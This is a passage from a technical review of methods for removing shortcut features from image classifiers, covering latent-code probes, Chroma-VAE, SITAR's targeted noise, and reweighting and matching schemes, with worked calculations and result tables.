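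In all six datasets, the spurious dimension ranked in the top three on both measures. A dimension picked at random out of 32 has a 9% chance of ranking in the top three on one measure, so these ranks are informative. The chance is 30% for the lemon dataset, which has only ten dimensions. Every dataset had a shortcut, and five of the six shortcuts were already known, so the study doesn't show how often a judge would find a "shortcut" in clean data.

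In a split code, the dimensions to examine are those of z2, since the label loss makes z1 predictive by design. If the highest-ranking dimensions of z2 change the digit's shape but not its colour, the split has probably worked. Results are harder to interpret when a dimension changes both, as happened in the models that Träuble and colleagues trained on strongly correlated factors. A shortcut spread thinly over many dimensions may escape notice because none ranks high.

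### Probes

A probe is a classifier trained to predict the spurious feature from one part of the code. The main concern is what the final classifier could extract from z2, and a probe measures this more directly than the other tests do. If the final classifier takes the noiseless means as input, the probe should too.

The probe needs data in which the label and the spurious feature are unrelated. Otherwise, it can use the core feature to guess the spurious one. Suppose z2 contains only the shape of a digit. Shape and colour point to the same label in 70% of ColoredMNIST training images, so a probe on such data can predict the colour from the shape with 70% accuracy. In a version of Waterbirds with as many waterbirds as landbirds, a probe would predict the background from the bird with 95% accuracy.

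Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, demonstrated this effect with text. They trained a model to detect contradictions between sentences, using only examples without negation words, so that it had no reason to encode negation. A probe for negation was right about 50% of the time when negation and contradiction were unrelated in the probe's data. The probe's accuracy rose as they strengthened the correlation between the two, although the model stayed the same.

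There is also a proof that a probe may use core features even if it doesn't need them. This can happen when the spurious feature alone would give 100% accuracy, because the core features can still widen the margin between the classes for the hardest examples. Deleting whatever the probe uses can then remove core features that the classifier needs. One method that does this reduced the contradiction classifier to guessing at every level of correlation except zero.

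The simplest remedy is to use equal numbers of images from every group. For Waterbirds, this leaves only 224 training images, since there are just 56 waterbirds on land. Another option is to keep the skewed data and allow for the correlation. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, calculate the highest AUC that the label alone makes possible:

highest AUC from the label = (1 + D) / 2

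Here D is the difference in one label's frequency between the two values of the spurious feature. In the balanced Waterbirds example, D is 95% − 5% = 90%, so the limit is 0.95. A probe AUC above the limit proves leakage, but one below it is inconclusive, so He and colleagues also measure the AUC separately within each label.

Measuring within each label can expose leakage that a balanced dataset hides. For example, z2 might contain a digit's shape and a number that indicates whether its colour matches that shape. If all combinations of shape and colour are equally common, the colour cannot be predicted from the number alone, but the number and the shape together determine it exactly. Logistic regression would find no relation, while a small neural network, or a separate probe for each shape, could recover the colour perfectly.

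### Why one probe is not enough

He and colleagues show how a single probe can mislead. They study a method that removes every linear trace of an attribute from the codes of pretrained image models. The method guarantees that a linear probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used for the removal. That score doesn't show whether a linear probe could detect the attribute in new images, and a small neural network may still recover it. After such a removal from codes of chest X-rays, a probe without access to the diagnosis detected chest tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would, but chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

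In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) distinguish how much information a code contains from how easy that information is to use. A linear probe can easily recover a feature from a noisy copy of it, but the noise limits the accuracy of every probe. The original image is nearly useless to a linear probe, but a flexible enough probe can recover the feature more accurately from the image than from the noisy copy. Eastwood and colleagues therefore train a series of increasingly flexible probes and plot the error of each. For z2, the error should stay at chance however flexible the probe is.

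Different kinds of probes also miss different things:

| Probe | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Small, consistent shifts over many dimensions | Colour that depends on a combination of dimensions |
| Nearest neighbours | Irregular patterns in a small code | Traces that are small next to the rest of the code |
| Small neural network | Combinations of dimensions | Patterns that need more data or a larger network |

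Both parts are worth probing for both features. The probe should easily predict the spurious feature from z1, which also confirms that the probe works, and it should be able to predict the label from z2. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* does this with a probe that takes a vote among the 30 nearest codes. In one experiment, classifiers with a split code and no decoder were trained to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and stroke thickness matched the label in 95% of training images. The probe's accuracy is for balanced test data, where guessing gives 50%, and the last column is for test data with the correlation reversed.

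| Training | Digit from z2 | Thickness from z2 | Digit from z1 | Thickness from z1 | AUC, reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87% | 80% | 52% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Balanced groups | 86% | 84% | 50% | 100% | 0.97 |
| Balanced groups and a distance correlation penalty | 93% | 52% | 50% | 100% | 0.98 |

The last two models classify reversed data about equally well, but only one has removed thickness from z2. Results were similar on two sets of medical images. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that the code is free of leakage, partly because the harm from leakage depends on the final classifier.

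A probe accuracy slightly above or below 50% may be due to chance. With 500 test images, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so an accuracy of 53% is compatible with no leakage.

### Whether a person has to decide what is spurious

Even a perfect set of tests would show only which features each part contains, not which of them are spurious. Müller and colleagues argue that a human has to judge this, because a model learns from statistics alone and has no information about the world beyond its dataset. They criticise Chroma-VAE for not involving a human in this decision. Adebayo and colleagues also say that the decision ultimately requires expertise in the subject.

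In the dominoes data of Yang and colleagues, the digit and the garment are fully correlated, and they declare the garment to be the core feature. Someone who wanted to classify digits could use the same images and labels, with the garment as the shortcut. An algorithm that receives only this dataset must treat both cases alike, so it can't be right in both.

Automatic methods avoid this by making an assumption. Chroma-VAE assumes that the spurious feature is the one that predicts the label with the least information. This is plausible for a blue square, but it could be wrong for the lemons. Müller and colleagues found that a classifier recognised bad lemons by their brown patches, which are a good reason to reject a lemon. If brown patches were also the easiest predictor to encode, Chroma-VAE would put them in z1 and the final classifier could not use them.

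Methods that use several environments can better identify core features, because data from several hospitals give evidence about which features stay linked to the label. But these methods assume that the link between spurious features and the label varies across the available hospitals. A mark that accompanies the disease in every hospital would wrongly count as a core feature.

Human judges also make mistakes. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts could not detect that the classifier relied on one with any of the three kinds of explanation in the study. Among those who had been told, only one kind helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. The study did not test latent traversals, which may be easier to interpret,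 but Müller and colleagues did not measure how often their judges were right or agreed with each other.

The two sides are closer in practice than the dispute suggests. Yang and colleagues also rely on human judgement when the shortcut is known, since they recommend looking at partial reconstructions to choose the size of z1. This takes little work if three dimensions are usually enough to look at. The people who collected the data are probably the best judges, because the zoom of a lemon photograph and the position of a patient both depend on how somebody took the picture.

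## Retraining the classifier on the latent code

If the checks suggest that z1 holds the spurious feature, the classifier can be retrained on z2. In this second stage of Chroma-VAE, Yang and colleagues freeze the encoder, discard the label head on z1, compute the mean of z2 for every training image, and train a new classifier to predict the label from these means. The encoder has to stay frozen because the label loss would otherwise train it to encode the digit's colour in z2, as it did in z1 during the first stage.

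The new classifier can take three forms:

- **Nearest neighbours.** For a new image, one finds the k training images with the closest z2 means and takes the most common label among them. Yang and colleagues set k to √N, where N is the number of training images. For the 60,000 digits of MNIST, that is about 245.
- **A small neural network.** It takes the z2 mean as input and minimises the usual cross-entropy.
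- **An image classifier on partial reconstructions.** The decoder turns each z2 back into an image, with random noise in place of z1, and an ordinary image network learns from the results.

With partial reconstructions, a digit can get a new random colour each time the decoder generates it, so colour no longer predicts the label in the training images. But these images lack the details that the decoder blurs. Yang and colleagues propose this form but don't report separate scores for it.

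### Results on coloured digits

On ColoredMNIST, the new classifier did much better than ordinary training once the colours were reversed:

| Classifier | Colours as in training | Colours reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.8% | 17.8% |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Label head on z1 | 89.0% | 14.5% |
| Nearest neighbours on z2 | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| Limit for shape alone | 75% | 75% |

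(JTT trains a classifier briefly, then trains another with more weight on the examples that the first one got wrong.)

The label head scores low on reversed colours, which is a good sign because it shows that z1 contains the colour. The classifier on z2 is within three points of the limit, and reversing the colours hardly changes its score, so it relies little on colour. But z2 may still contain colour in a form that a nearest-neighbour classifier can't use.

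Yang and colleagues say that nearest neighbours worked better on z2 than a small network, but they don't give the network's score. The difference could be due to label noise, which would be harmless, or to leakage. A quarter of the labels in ColoredMNIST are flipped. A vote among 245 neighbours averages out the flips, whereas with a single neighbour, a flipped label becomes the prediction. Even if that neighbour always showed the right kind of digit, its label would match the test label only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. A network that memorises its training labels has the same problem.

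### Results with the blue square

The hair-colour task with the blue square gives more evidence about leakage. Yang and colleagues tested their classifiers with the squares in three arrangements:

| Test faces | ERM | Classifier on z2 | Trained without squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square on every blond face | 99.83% | 95.57% | 95.58% |
| No squares | 90.90% | 91.82% | 94.57% |
| Square on every other face | 4.45% | 87.24% | 92.07% |

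Yang and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two columns to useful features that ended up in z1 instead of z2. They also conclude that the classifier on z2 gained no unfair advantage from the squares, since the two models are equally accurate when every blond face has a square.

The scores suggest that it did gain one. Removing the squares from the blond faces changes only those faces, and it lowers the overall accuracy of the classifier on z2 by 3.75 points. How large an effect this is depends on how many of the test faces are blond, and the ERM scores give an upper limit. Adding squares to the other faces lowers the ERM score by 86.45 points, so those faces make up at least 86.45% of the test set and blond faces at most 13.55%. This fits the CelebA test split, in which Pal and colleagues count 2,660 blond faces among 19,962.

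Since so few faces account for the loss of 3.75 points, the square raised the share of blond faces recognised by the classifier on z2 by about 28 percentage points. The same calculation gives 7 or 8 points for the model trained without squares. The classifier on z2 therefore seems to use the square to some extent, and leakage probably explains part of the gap that Yang and colleagues attribute to lost features.

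The 87.24% accuracy with the squares on the wrong faces is also less impressive given the class sizes, because a classifier that labeled every face "not blond" would score at least 86.45% in all three arrangements. Accuracy for each group would be more informative, but Yang and colleagues do not report it for this test.

### Whether the shortcut is gone or only smaller

Pal and colleagues (November 2025, revised 2026) raise the most serious objection to the second stage. When they replaced nearest neighbours with logistic regression or a small neural network, most of Chroma-VAE's robustness disappeared. They attribute this to the first stage scaling the shortcut down in z2 without removing it. Nearest neighbours depend on distances, so a property that varies only slightly has little effect on them, whereas a classifier with adjustable weights can scale it up again.

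Suppose that z2 stores the shape of a digit as +1 or −1 and its colour as +0.05 or −0.05. A test digit has shape +1 and colour −0.05. Its squared distance is 0.1² = 0.01 to a training digit with the same shape but the other colour, and 2² = 4 to one with the same colour but the other shape. The nearest neighbours therefore share the test digit's shape. Real codes also vary in slant, thickness and much else, and a difference of 0.01 is negligible next to that variation.

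A linear classifier multiplies each dimension by a weight and adds up the results. If shape is ±1 with a weight of 1 and colour is ±0.05, a weight of 20 on colour makes it as influential as shape. With any larger weight, colour decides the class whenever the two disagree.

Logistic regression would choose an even larger weight on ColoredMNIST. Colour matches the label 90% of the time, so in the best classifier it shifts the log-odds by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in either direction. Shape matches 75% of the time and should shift them by ln 3 ≈ 1.1. If colour is stored as ±0.05, a shift of 2.2 requires a weight of 44, and the predictions are then the same as if colour had not been scaled down. A penalty on large weights or stopping the training early would keep the weight below 44, so the damage depends on how the classifier is trained.

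The objection is weaker when the training set is fully correlated and has clean labels. Colour and shape then both separate the classes perfectly, and logistic regression trained by gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary weights each dimension in proportion to its scale, which here is 1 for shape and 0.05 for colour. The conflicting test digit gets a score proportional to 1 − 0.0025, so the classifier predicts its class from shape.

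Scale matters more for neural networks. Hermann and colleagues studied a simplified model of wide two-layer networks. They proved that a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) favours the larger of two equally predictive features, while a linear network's reliance on a feature does not depend on its scale. In one experiment, networks relied too much on a feature that was 64 times as large as another, even though the larger feature indicated the label 85% of the time and the smaller one 90%. Scaling the colour down should therefore protect a neural network better than it protects logistic regression. Pal and colleagues say that small networks lose the robustness too, but they give no scores for either kind of classifier.

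Their comparison on ColoredMNIST repeats the 72.4% that Yang and colleagues got with nearest neighbours, so it doesn't provide the missing evidence. The objection is plausible, and the results with the blue square support it, but the size of the effect is unknown.

It does cast doubt on Yang and colleagues' broader claim that the choice of the second classifier is highly flexible, because z2 is supposed to be free of the shortcut. They name the classifier they used only for ColoredMNIST, and not for the blue square, gender or smiling on CelebA, the dominoes or the chest X-rays, so the paper gives no clear evidence that the method works with anything other than nearest neighbours.

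Anyone with a trained model can test this with little compute by fitting a logistic regression to z2. On ColoredMNIST, leakage would raise its accuracy above 75% on colours like those in training and lower it on reversed colours, whereas memorised label noise would lower accuracy on both. Another test is to divide each dimension of z2 by its standard deviation and run nearest neighbours again. If colour has its own dimension, this gives it the same scale as the others, and the robustness should disappear.

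A simple remedy is to train the second classifier on codes sampled from the encoder's distribution instead of on the distribution's means, because the encoder's noise hides faint traces of colour. This fails if the colour is in a dimension that also stores the shape precisely, since the noise there is small. The method of Pal and colleagues solves this by adding more noise where the shortcut is expected to be.

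### Training the classifier to ignore the shortcut

Pal and colleagues call their method SITAR, for "Shortcut Invariance via Targeted Anisotropic Regularization". It keeps the whole code, including the shortcut, and trains the classifier so that its output hardly changes when the shortcut does. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder turns every image in the batch into a mean μ and a random code z, as in any VAE, and the decoder reconstructs the image from z.
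2. Each dimension j gets a score, which is the absolute correlation between its mean and the label across the batch: vⱼ = |corr(μⱼ, y)|.
3. Noise in proportion to the score produces a second code, z̄ⱼ = zⱼ + α × vⱼ × eⱼ, where eⱼ is standard normal noise and α sets the overall strength.
4. The classifier f computes its outputs for both codes. These outputs are logits, the numbers that a softmax function turns into probabilities.
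5. One gradient step on the total loss updates the encoder, the decoder and the classifier.

The loss for an image is

L = VAE loss + CE(y, f(z̄)) + κ × ‖f(z̄) − f(z)‖²

The VAE loss is the reconstruction loss plus β times the KL term. The cross-entropy trains the classifier to predict the label despite the noise, and the last term, for consistency, penalises any change in its output due to the noise. The weight κ scales the consistency term. Gradients do not flow through the scores v, so the encoder does not learn to change them directly. At test time, the classifier uses the mean μ with no extra noise.

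Unlike Chroma-VAE, this method has only one training stage and doesn't require choosing how many dimensions to reserve for the shortcut. A dimension that mixes colour with shape still contributes to the prediction, but with less influence.

### The penalty that the noise creates

Pal and colleagues show that, for small α, the noise has roughly the same effect as a penalty on the classifier's slope along each dimension. Let δᵢ = α × vᵢ × eᵢ be the noise in dimension i, and let Jᵢ be the slope of the outputs along that dimension, a vector with one entry per class. To first order,

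f(z + δ) − f(z) ≈ Σ Jᵢ × δᵢ

The noise has mean zero and variance α²vᵢ² in dimension i, and it is independent between dimensions. When one squares this change and averages over the noise, the products of different dimensions cancel out, so the consistency term becomes

κ × α² × Σ vᵢ² × ‖Jᵢ‖²

For the cross-entropy, one expands the loss to second order around the clean output. If H is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the outputs, the quadratic part averages to

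½ × α² × Σ vᵢ² × Jᵢᵀ H Jᵢ

Both penalties grow with vᵢ². On ColoredMNIST, Pal and colleagues found a colour dimension with a score of about 0.72, so the penalties for a slope along it are about 50 times as large as for the same slope along a dimension with a score of 0.1.

This kind of result is older than SITAR. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the same cross-entropy penalty for equal noise on all the units of a layer. For a softmax classifier with probabilities p, they give H as

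Hᵢᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), Hᵢⱼ = −pᵢpⱼ for i ≠ j

With two classes, the penalty for a dimension is ½ × α² × vᵢ² × p(1 − p) × wᵢ², where wᵢ is the slope of the difference between the two logits. Wager, Wang and Liang found the same factor p(1 − p) for logistic regression with noisy inputs in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013). The factor is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as the prediction becomes certain, so the cross-entropy penalty is weak when the shortcut makes the classifier confident. The consistency penalty does not contain this factor.

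The theorem of Pal and colleagues omits a term. Their proof assumes that the average change in the output is zero because the average noise is zero. This is true for a linear classifier, but a curved one changes on average by

½ × α² × Σ vᵢ² × ∂²f/∂zᵢ²

This term is of the same order as the penalty, so the cross-entropy part should also include it, multiplied by the gradient of the loss. The consistency penalty is correct. The omission may be minor in practice, because SITAR's classifier has a single hidden layer of ReLU units and is therefore linear except where the noise switches a unit on or off. Camuto and colleagues put such terms into a remainder and found that it was smaller than the main penalty in networks with 256 units per layer, at the start of training and over the first 100 steps.

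### Results and ablations on ColoredMNIST

With the usual 90% link between colour and label, SITAR does about as well as Chroma-VAE with nearest neighbours. It scored 71.8% on colours like those in training and 72.5% on reversed colours. Pal and colleagues also tested a fully correlated training set. The table gives accuracy on reversed colours:

| Training digits whose colour matches the label | ERM | JTT | SITAR |
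|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.3% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 70.3% |

Learning from Failure (LfF), another method that gives more weight to examples that a biased classifier gets wrong, also scored 0% without conflicting examples. A classifier scores 0% if it always follows colour and colour always indicates the wrong label. JTT and LfF can't correct this because they have no conflicting examples to give more weight to. SITAR lost only about two points, since its noise depends on the correlation with the label, not on exceptions to it.

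Pal and colleagues varied the parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter:

| Change | Accuracy on reversed colours |
|---|---|
| Very small α | About 10%, like ERM |
| Larger α | Levels off at about 65–70% |
| Equal noise in every dimension | Close to ERM |
| No consistency term (κ = 0) | Like ERM |
| κ = 0.01 or 0.1 | Small improvement, slow training |
| κ = 1, 5 or 10 | Close to the 75% limit |

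The equal-noise result is good evidence that the targeting matters. Setting every score to 1 lowers accuracy, even though it increases the noise on colour, whose score was only 0.72. The extra noise presumably makes the shape just as hard to use.

Without the consistency term (κ = 0), the classifier behaved as if there were no noise, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. According to the theorem, noise and cross-entropy alone should penalise reliance on colour. Pal and colleagues also say that the noise makes the shortcut dimensions uninformative, which should force the classifier to use other features.

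The likely reason is that the noise in this experiment, with α = 1, was too weak. If red and green digits had means of +1 and −1 in the colour dimension, noise with a standard deviation of 0.72 would make a digit look like the other colour only 8% of the time. The noisy colour would therefore still match the label about 83% of the time, more often than the shape does.

Even the best possible classifier for such noisy codes would follow colour rather than shape at test time whenever the two disagree. For this classifier, a clean colour value of +1 makes the matching label about 7.6 times as likely as the other, whereas shape favours its label by only 3 to 1. Accuracy on reversed colours would therefore be 10%, the same as without noise. Under these assumptions, α would have to exceed about 1.6 for the classifier to follow shape instead.

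The cross-entropy penalty is therefore too small to change which feature determines the prediction. If the two logits have equal and opposite slopes, the cross-entropy penalty at p = 0.9 is 0.045 × α²v²w², while the consistency penalty at κ = 1 is 0.5 × α²v²w², about eleven times as large. At κ = 0.1 the two are about equal, which fits the small improvement there. So the consistency term accounts for most of the improvement, and the theorem's small-noise formula explains the effect of the cross-entropy term less well.

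The role of β also looks different in light of the formula. As an earlier section mentioned, SITAR fails on ColoredMNIST when β is small, and Pal and colleagues attribute this to colour spreading over many dimensions. The penalty does get weaker in that case. Suppose that a property has correlation ρ with the label and is spread evenly over k independent dimensions. Each dimension then has a score of ρ/√k, and to give the property a total weight of w, the classifier needs a slope of w/√k along each. The sum of the terms vᵢ²wᵢ² is

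k × (ρ²/k) × (w²/k) = ρ²w²/k

Spreading colour over ten dimensions therefore cuts its penalty to a tenth.

But a small β could also weaken the method in a simpler way. The scores don't change if red and green digits move further apart in the code, so the amount of noise stays the same but hides less of the colour. Moving them apart lowers the label loss, and only the KL term limits it. A mean of ±10 adds about 50 nats to the KL term, which raises the loss by 50 nats at β = 1 but by only 0.5 at β = 0.01. The published ablation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, but measuring the distance between red and green codes at each β would.

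Tuning SITAR without group labels has the same problem as tuning Chroma-VAE. Pal and colleagues say that a validation set taken from the training data, without group labels, is enough to tune α, β and κ, and they select models by class-balanced accuracy on it. On ColoredMNIST, that rule would favour adding no noise, since ERM scored 89.7% on data like the training set and SITAR scored 71.8%.

### Whether correlation with the label identifies the shortcut

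SITAR depends on the premise that the dimensions encoding the shortcut correlate more strongly with the label than those encoding the core feature. Pal and colleagues support this premise with two examples. On ColoredMNIST, altering the highest-scoring dimension changed the digit's colour and mostly preserved its shape, while altering low-scoring dimensions changed the shape. On CelebA, one dimension scored much higher than the others, and altering it made faces look more male or more female while the hair stayed almost the same.

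ColoredMNIST is a poor test of the premise because the dataset makes it true. With two equally common labels, a two-valued feature that matches the label 90% of the time, as colour does, has a correlation of 0.8 with it. One that matches 75% of the time, as shape does, has a correlation of 0.5. Colour would therefore get the higher score even if the VAE stored shape in a single dimension.

In many other datasets, such as Waterbirds, the core feature is the better predictor. With equal numbers of both kinds of bird, the label's correlation would be 1 with the bird and 0.9 with the background. If each had its own dimension, the bird's dimension would get more noise. Hermann and colleagues define a shortcut as the feature that is easier to extract but less predictive, so the premise is false for such shortcuts at the level of features.

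It can still be true of individual dimensions, because a VAE may store a simple shortcut in one dimension and spread a complicated core feature over many. By the formula above, the total penalty is 0.1 × w² for a core feature that determines the label and is spread over ten dimensions, but 0.81 × w² for a shortcut stored in a single dimension with a correlation of 0.9. The method then suppresses the shortcut even though the core feature is the better predictor. The method therefore depends on how compactly the VAE stores each feature, which is close to what Chroma-VAE assumes.

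The best independent evidence comes from the rankings by Müller and colleagues, in which the shortcut's dimension came first on ColoredMNIST but only second or third on Waterbirds and CelebA. If SITAR's scores had the same order, one or two other dimensions would get more noise than the shortcut's. This isn't always harmful, since those dimensions may contain other parts of the shortcut, but they may also contain the core feature.

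The comparison is not exact, because those rankings did not use correlation. For CelebA, Pal and colleagues also trained their classifiers on data without blond men or dark-haired women, which makes gender a perfect predictor of the label. If they computed the scores on the same data, that alone could have put gender at the top of the ranking.

The correlation also misses some relationships. If a dimension is near zero for one class and strongly positive or negative for the other, its correlation with the label can be zero, even though a small network could use it to predict the label perfectly. The dimension then gets no noise, so a shortcut encoded in it would not be penalized.

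A wrong score can do more harm in SITAR than a poor ranking in the method of Müller and colleagues, because SITAR applies the noise automatically instead of leaving the decision to a person. If a core feature is easy to store, like the brown patches on bad lemons, it may get the most noise, and the mistake wouldn't show up in the loss. It therefore makes sense to train the VAE alone first, compute the scores, and look at what the highest-scoring dimensions change in the image. If one of them controls the core feature, its score can be set to zero before training the classifier.

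## Reweighting the training data by the latent code

Reweighting keeps the original images as the classifier's input and uses the code only to calculate how much weight each training example gets, whereas retraining on z2 and adding noise to the code both change the input.

### The ideal weight

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give the ideal weight for an example with label y and spurious feature s:

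w = p(y) / p(y | s)

The numerator is the share of all examples that have this label, and the denominator is its share among examples with the same value of s. The training distribution is p(s) × p(y | s) × p(x | y, s), so multiplying by w replaces p(y | s) with p(y):

w × p(s) × p(y | s) × p(x | y, s) = p(s) × p(y) × p(x | y, s)

In the weighted data, the spurious feature therefore reveals nothing about the label, while the images within each group stay the same.

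On ColoredMNIST, each label makes up half the data, so a digit whose colour agrees with its label gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and one whose colour conflicts with its label gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. When the shape indicates label 0 and the colour indicates label 1, the earlier calculation gave probabilities of 0.075 for label 0 and 0.225 for label 1. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.375 and 0.125. The best classifier now follows shape, and it is right 75% of the time regardless of how colour correlates with the label.

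The cost is that a few examples carry much of the weight, which makes training noisier. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average of similar precision. With balanced labels and a two-valued feature that matches the label with probability p, it is 4p(1 − p) times the size of the dataset:

| Colour matches the label | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it conflicts | Effective share of the data |
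|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56 | 5 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.53 | 10 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.51 | 50 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.5 | No such examples | No solution |

With the real Waterbirds counts, each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land has a weight of 14.7. Together they carry 17% of the total weight, and the 4,795 training images have an effective sample size of about 1,190.

Reweighting cannot remove a perfect correlation, as the last row of the table shows. In a fully correlated training set, p(y | s) is 1 for every example, so all examples of a class get the same weight and the correlation remains. Puli and colleagues exclude this case from their derivation by assuming that every value of the spurious feature can occur with every label.

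### Estimating the weight

In practice, p(y | s) has to come from a model that predicts the label from the spurious feature alone, which *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) calls a biased model. Puli and colleagues built theirs without a VAE, using a part of the image that contains the spurious feature but little or none of the core feature: the most intense pixel of a coloured digit, the border of a bird photograph, or the edge of an X-ray outside the lungs.

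If such a model is flexible, it may memorise its training labels and give each of them a probability of 1, and the weights then correct nothing. Puli and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting: they split the data into parts and calculate the weights for each part with a model trained on the others. They say the model also needs careful calibration, because it may be overconfident. Suppose it assigns a probability of 98% to the label that the colour indicates, when the true figure is 90%. The weights become 0.51 for examples that agree with the colour and 25 for those that conflict with it. The conflicting examples then carry 84% of the total weight, so the classifier learns to predict the opposite label from the colour.

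Even perfect weights don't always suffice, because some features mix the label with the shortcut. The brightness of a lung on an X-ray, for instance, might depend on both the disease and the scanner. This brightness still helps to predict the disease in the weighted data, but its relation to the disease changes when the hospitals do. Puli and colleagues therefore add a second step, which trains the classifier's features under a penalty for dependence on s. Their main results come from both steps together, so they don't isolate the effect of the weights. The table shows accuracy on balanced classes after a 90% link in training has reversed:

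| Dataset | ERM | Weights and penalty | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST, zeros and ones only | 10% | 75% | 75%, the limit for shape alone |
| Waterbirds | 66% | 83% | 90%, trained on balanced backgrounds |
| Chest X-rays from two sources | 37% | 61% | None |

The X-ray classifier improved a lot but is still not much better than guessing. Puli and colleagues consider its accuracy too low for clinical use.

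The label head on z1 in a Chroma-VAE is already a candidate for the biased model, but its suitability depends on what else z1 holds. If z1 also holds the digit's shape, the weights make the label independent of both shape and colour, which leaves the new classifier nothing to learn from. If the labels are clean, a label head with access to the core feature predicts every label with near certainty, so all examples of a class get about the same weight. Core features in z1 therefore do as much harm here as they do when retraining on z2.

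### The debiasing VAE

Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, in *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (2019), derive sampling probabilities from the code without modelling the label at all. They built a face detector whose encoder has two outputs, a latent code and a prediction of whether the image shows a face. The detector and the VAE train together, and only face images train the decoder. In each pass through the data, the algorithm does the following:

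1. Encode the images and make a histogram Qᵢ of the values in each latent dimension i.
2. Give each image a sampling probability proportional to the product over all dimensions of 1 / (Qᵢ(zᵢ) + α).
3. Draw the training batches with these probabilities and update the network.

Images with unusual codes therefore appear more often. The smoothing constant α limits this increase. If 90% of images fall into one bin of a dimension and 10% into another, an image in the smaller bin is 9 times as likely to be drawn as one in the larger bin when α = 0, 5 times as likely when α = 0.1, and 1.7 times as likely when α = 1. With a very large α, sampling is effectively the same as in ordinary training.

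The training set had 200,000 celebrity faces from CelebA and 200,000 images of other things. Amini and colleagues tested the detector on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from African and European countries, grouped by gender and lighter or darker skin into four groups. Without resampling, the average accuracy was 95.1% and the variance between the groups was 28.8. Resampling with α = 0.001 raised the average accuracy to 97.4% and lowered the variance to 9.4, so the standard deviation fell from 5.4 to 3.1 percentage points.

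Most of the change in accuracy came from men with darker skin, and accuracy for men with lighter skin hardly changed. Accuracy for darker-skinned men always remained lower. Amini and colleagues attribute this gap to the small number of photographs of dark-skinned men in the training data, which resampling can repeat but not add to. All the test photographs show faces, so these scores measure missed faces but not false alarms.

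### Why rare examples are not always conflicting ones

The detector in this experiment did worse on dark-skinned men because its training data contained few of them. Skin tone does little to separate faces from images of other things, so it is not a shortcut as this report uses the term. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that the method would help with coloured digits or hospital marks.

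Bayes' rule shows when it would help. The ideal weight can also take the form

p(y) / p(y | s) = p(s) / p(s | y)

If all values of the spurious feature are equally common overall, the ideal weight is proportional to 1 / p(s | y), which is high when a value is rare within its class. Weights computed from a histogram of the colour dimension for each label of ColoredMNIST would therefore be 9 times higher for conflicting digits than for the others, which matches the ratio of 5 to 0.56.

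Reweighting with a histogram of all the digits together would change nothing, because red and green are equally common in the whole dataset. Only certain combinations of colour and label are rare, and a method that ignores the label can't detect them.

The other dimensions of the code cause trouble even with a separate histogram for each class. A digit may be unusual in its slant, thickness or position, and the method multiplies the weights from all the dimensions together. If α is close to zero, an image whose bins are half as full as a typical image's in ten dimensions gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, far more than the factor of 9 for colour. Similarly, some of the faces that Amini and colleagues found most likely to be resampled had darker skin, but others had hats, glasses, shadows or a tilted gaze.

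*SAGE* (2026), which uses inverse-density sampling to choose which kinds of synthetic training images to generate, acknowledges that some of the rare image clusters it gives more weight to may reflect only pose or lighting. This weighting suits a dataset that lacks variety, but removing a shortcut requires weights based on how the latent code and the label occur together.

### Causal balancing

Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, estimate that relation with a VAE for data from several environments. Their decoder receives the label along with the code, so the code can omit what the label already determines about the image and store the rest, such as colour or drawing style. Unlike in Chroma-VAE, the whole code is supposed to hold properties that may be spurious.

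Every environment has its own encoder and its own prior p(z | y), a Gaussian that depends on the class, while the decoder is the same for all. Once the model has been fitted, Bayes' rule turns the prior for an environment into the probability of each class given the code:

p(y | z) = p(z | y) × p(y) / Σ p(z | y′) × p(y′)

The sum runs over all classes y′. Statisticians call this probability a propensity score. In medical studies, it is the probability that a patient with certain characteristics receives a treatment, and comparing treated and untreated patients with the same score removes the influence of those characteristics. Here the label takes the place of the treatment.

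Wang and colleagues could divide by this score to get weights, but they use it to match examples instead:

1. Draw a random example from one environment.
2. Choose one or more other classes at random.
3. From each of these classes, take the example in the same environment whose score is closest to that of the first example.
4. Repeat for every environment, and train the classifier on the resulting batch.

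A red digit with label 1 then gets a red partner with label 0. When colour matches the label 90% of the time, nine in ten digits drawn get a partner whose colour conflicts with its label, so each conflicting digit appears about nine times as often as each of the others. The ideal weights give the same ratio.

With more than two classes, a single partner only weakens the correlation. If there are m classes and a partners for each example, exact matching changes the probability of a class given the code from p to

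(1 / (a + 1)) × (a / (m − 1) + p × (m − a − 1) / (m − 1))

Suppose a colour indicates one of ten classes with 90% probability. That probability falls to 19% with four partners and to 10% with nine, which is no better than guessing. But more partners mean more poor matches, so in practice the best number is often lower than m − 1.

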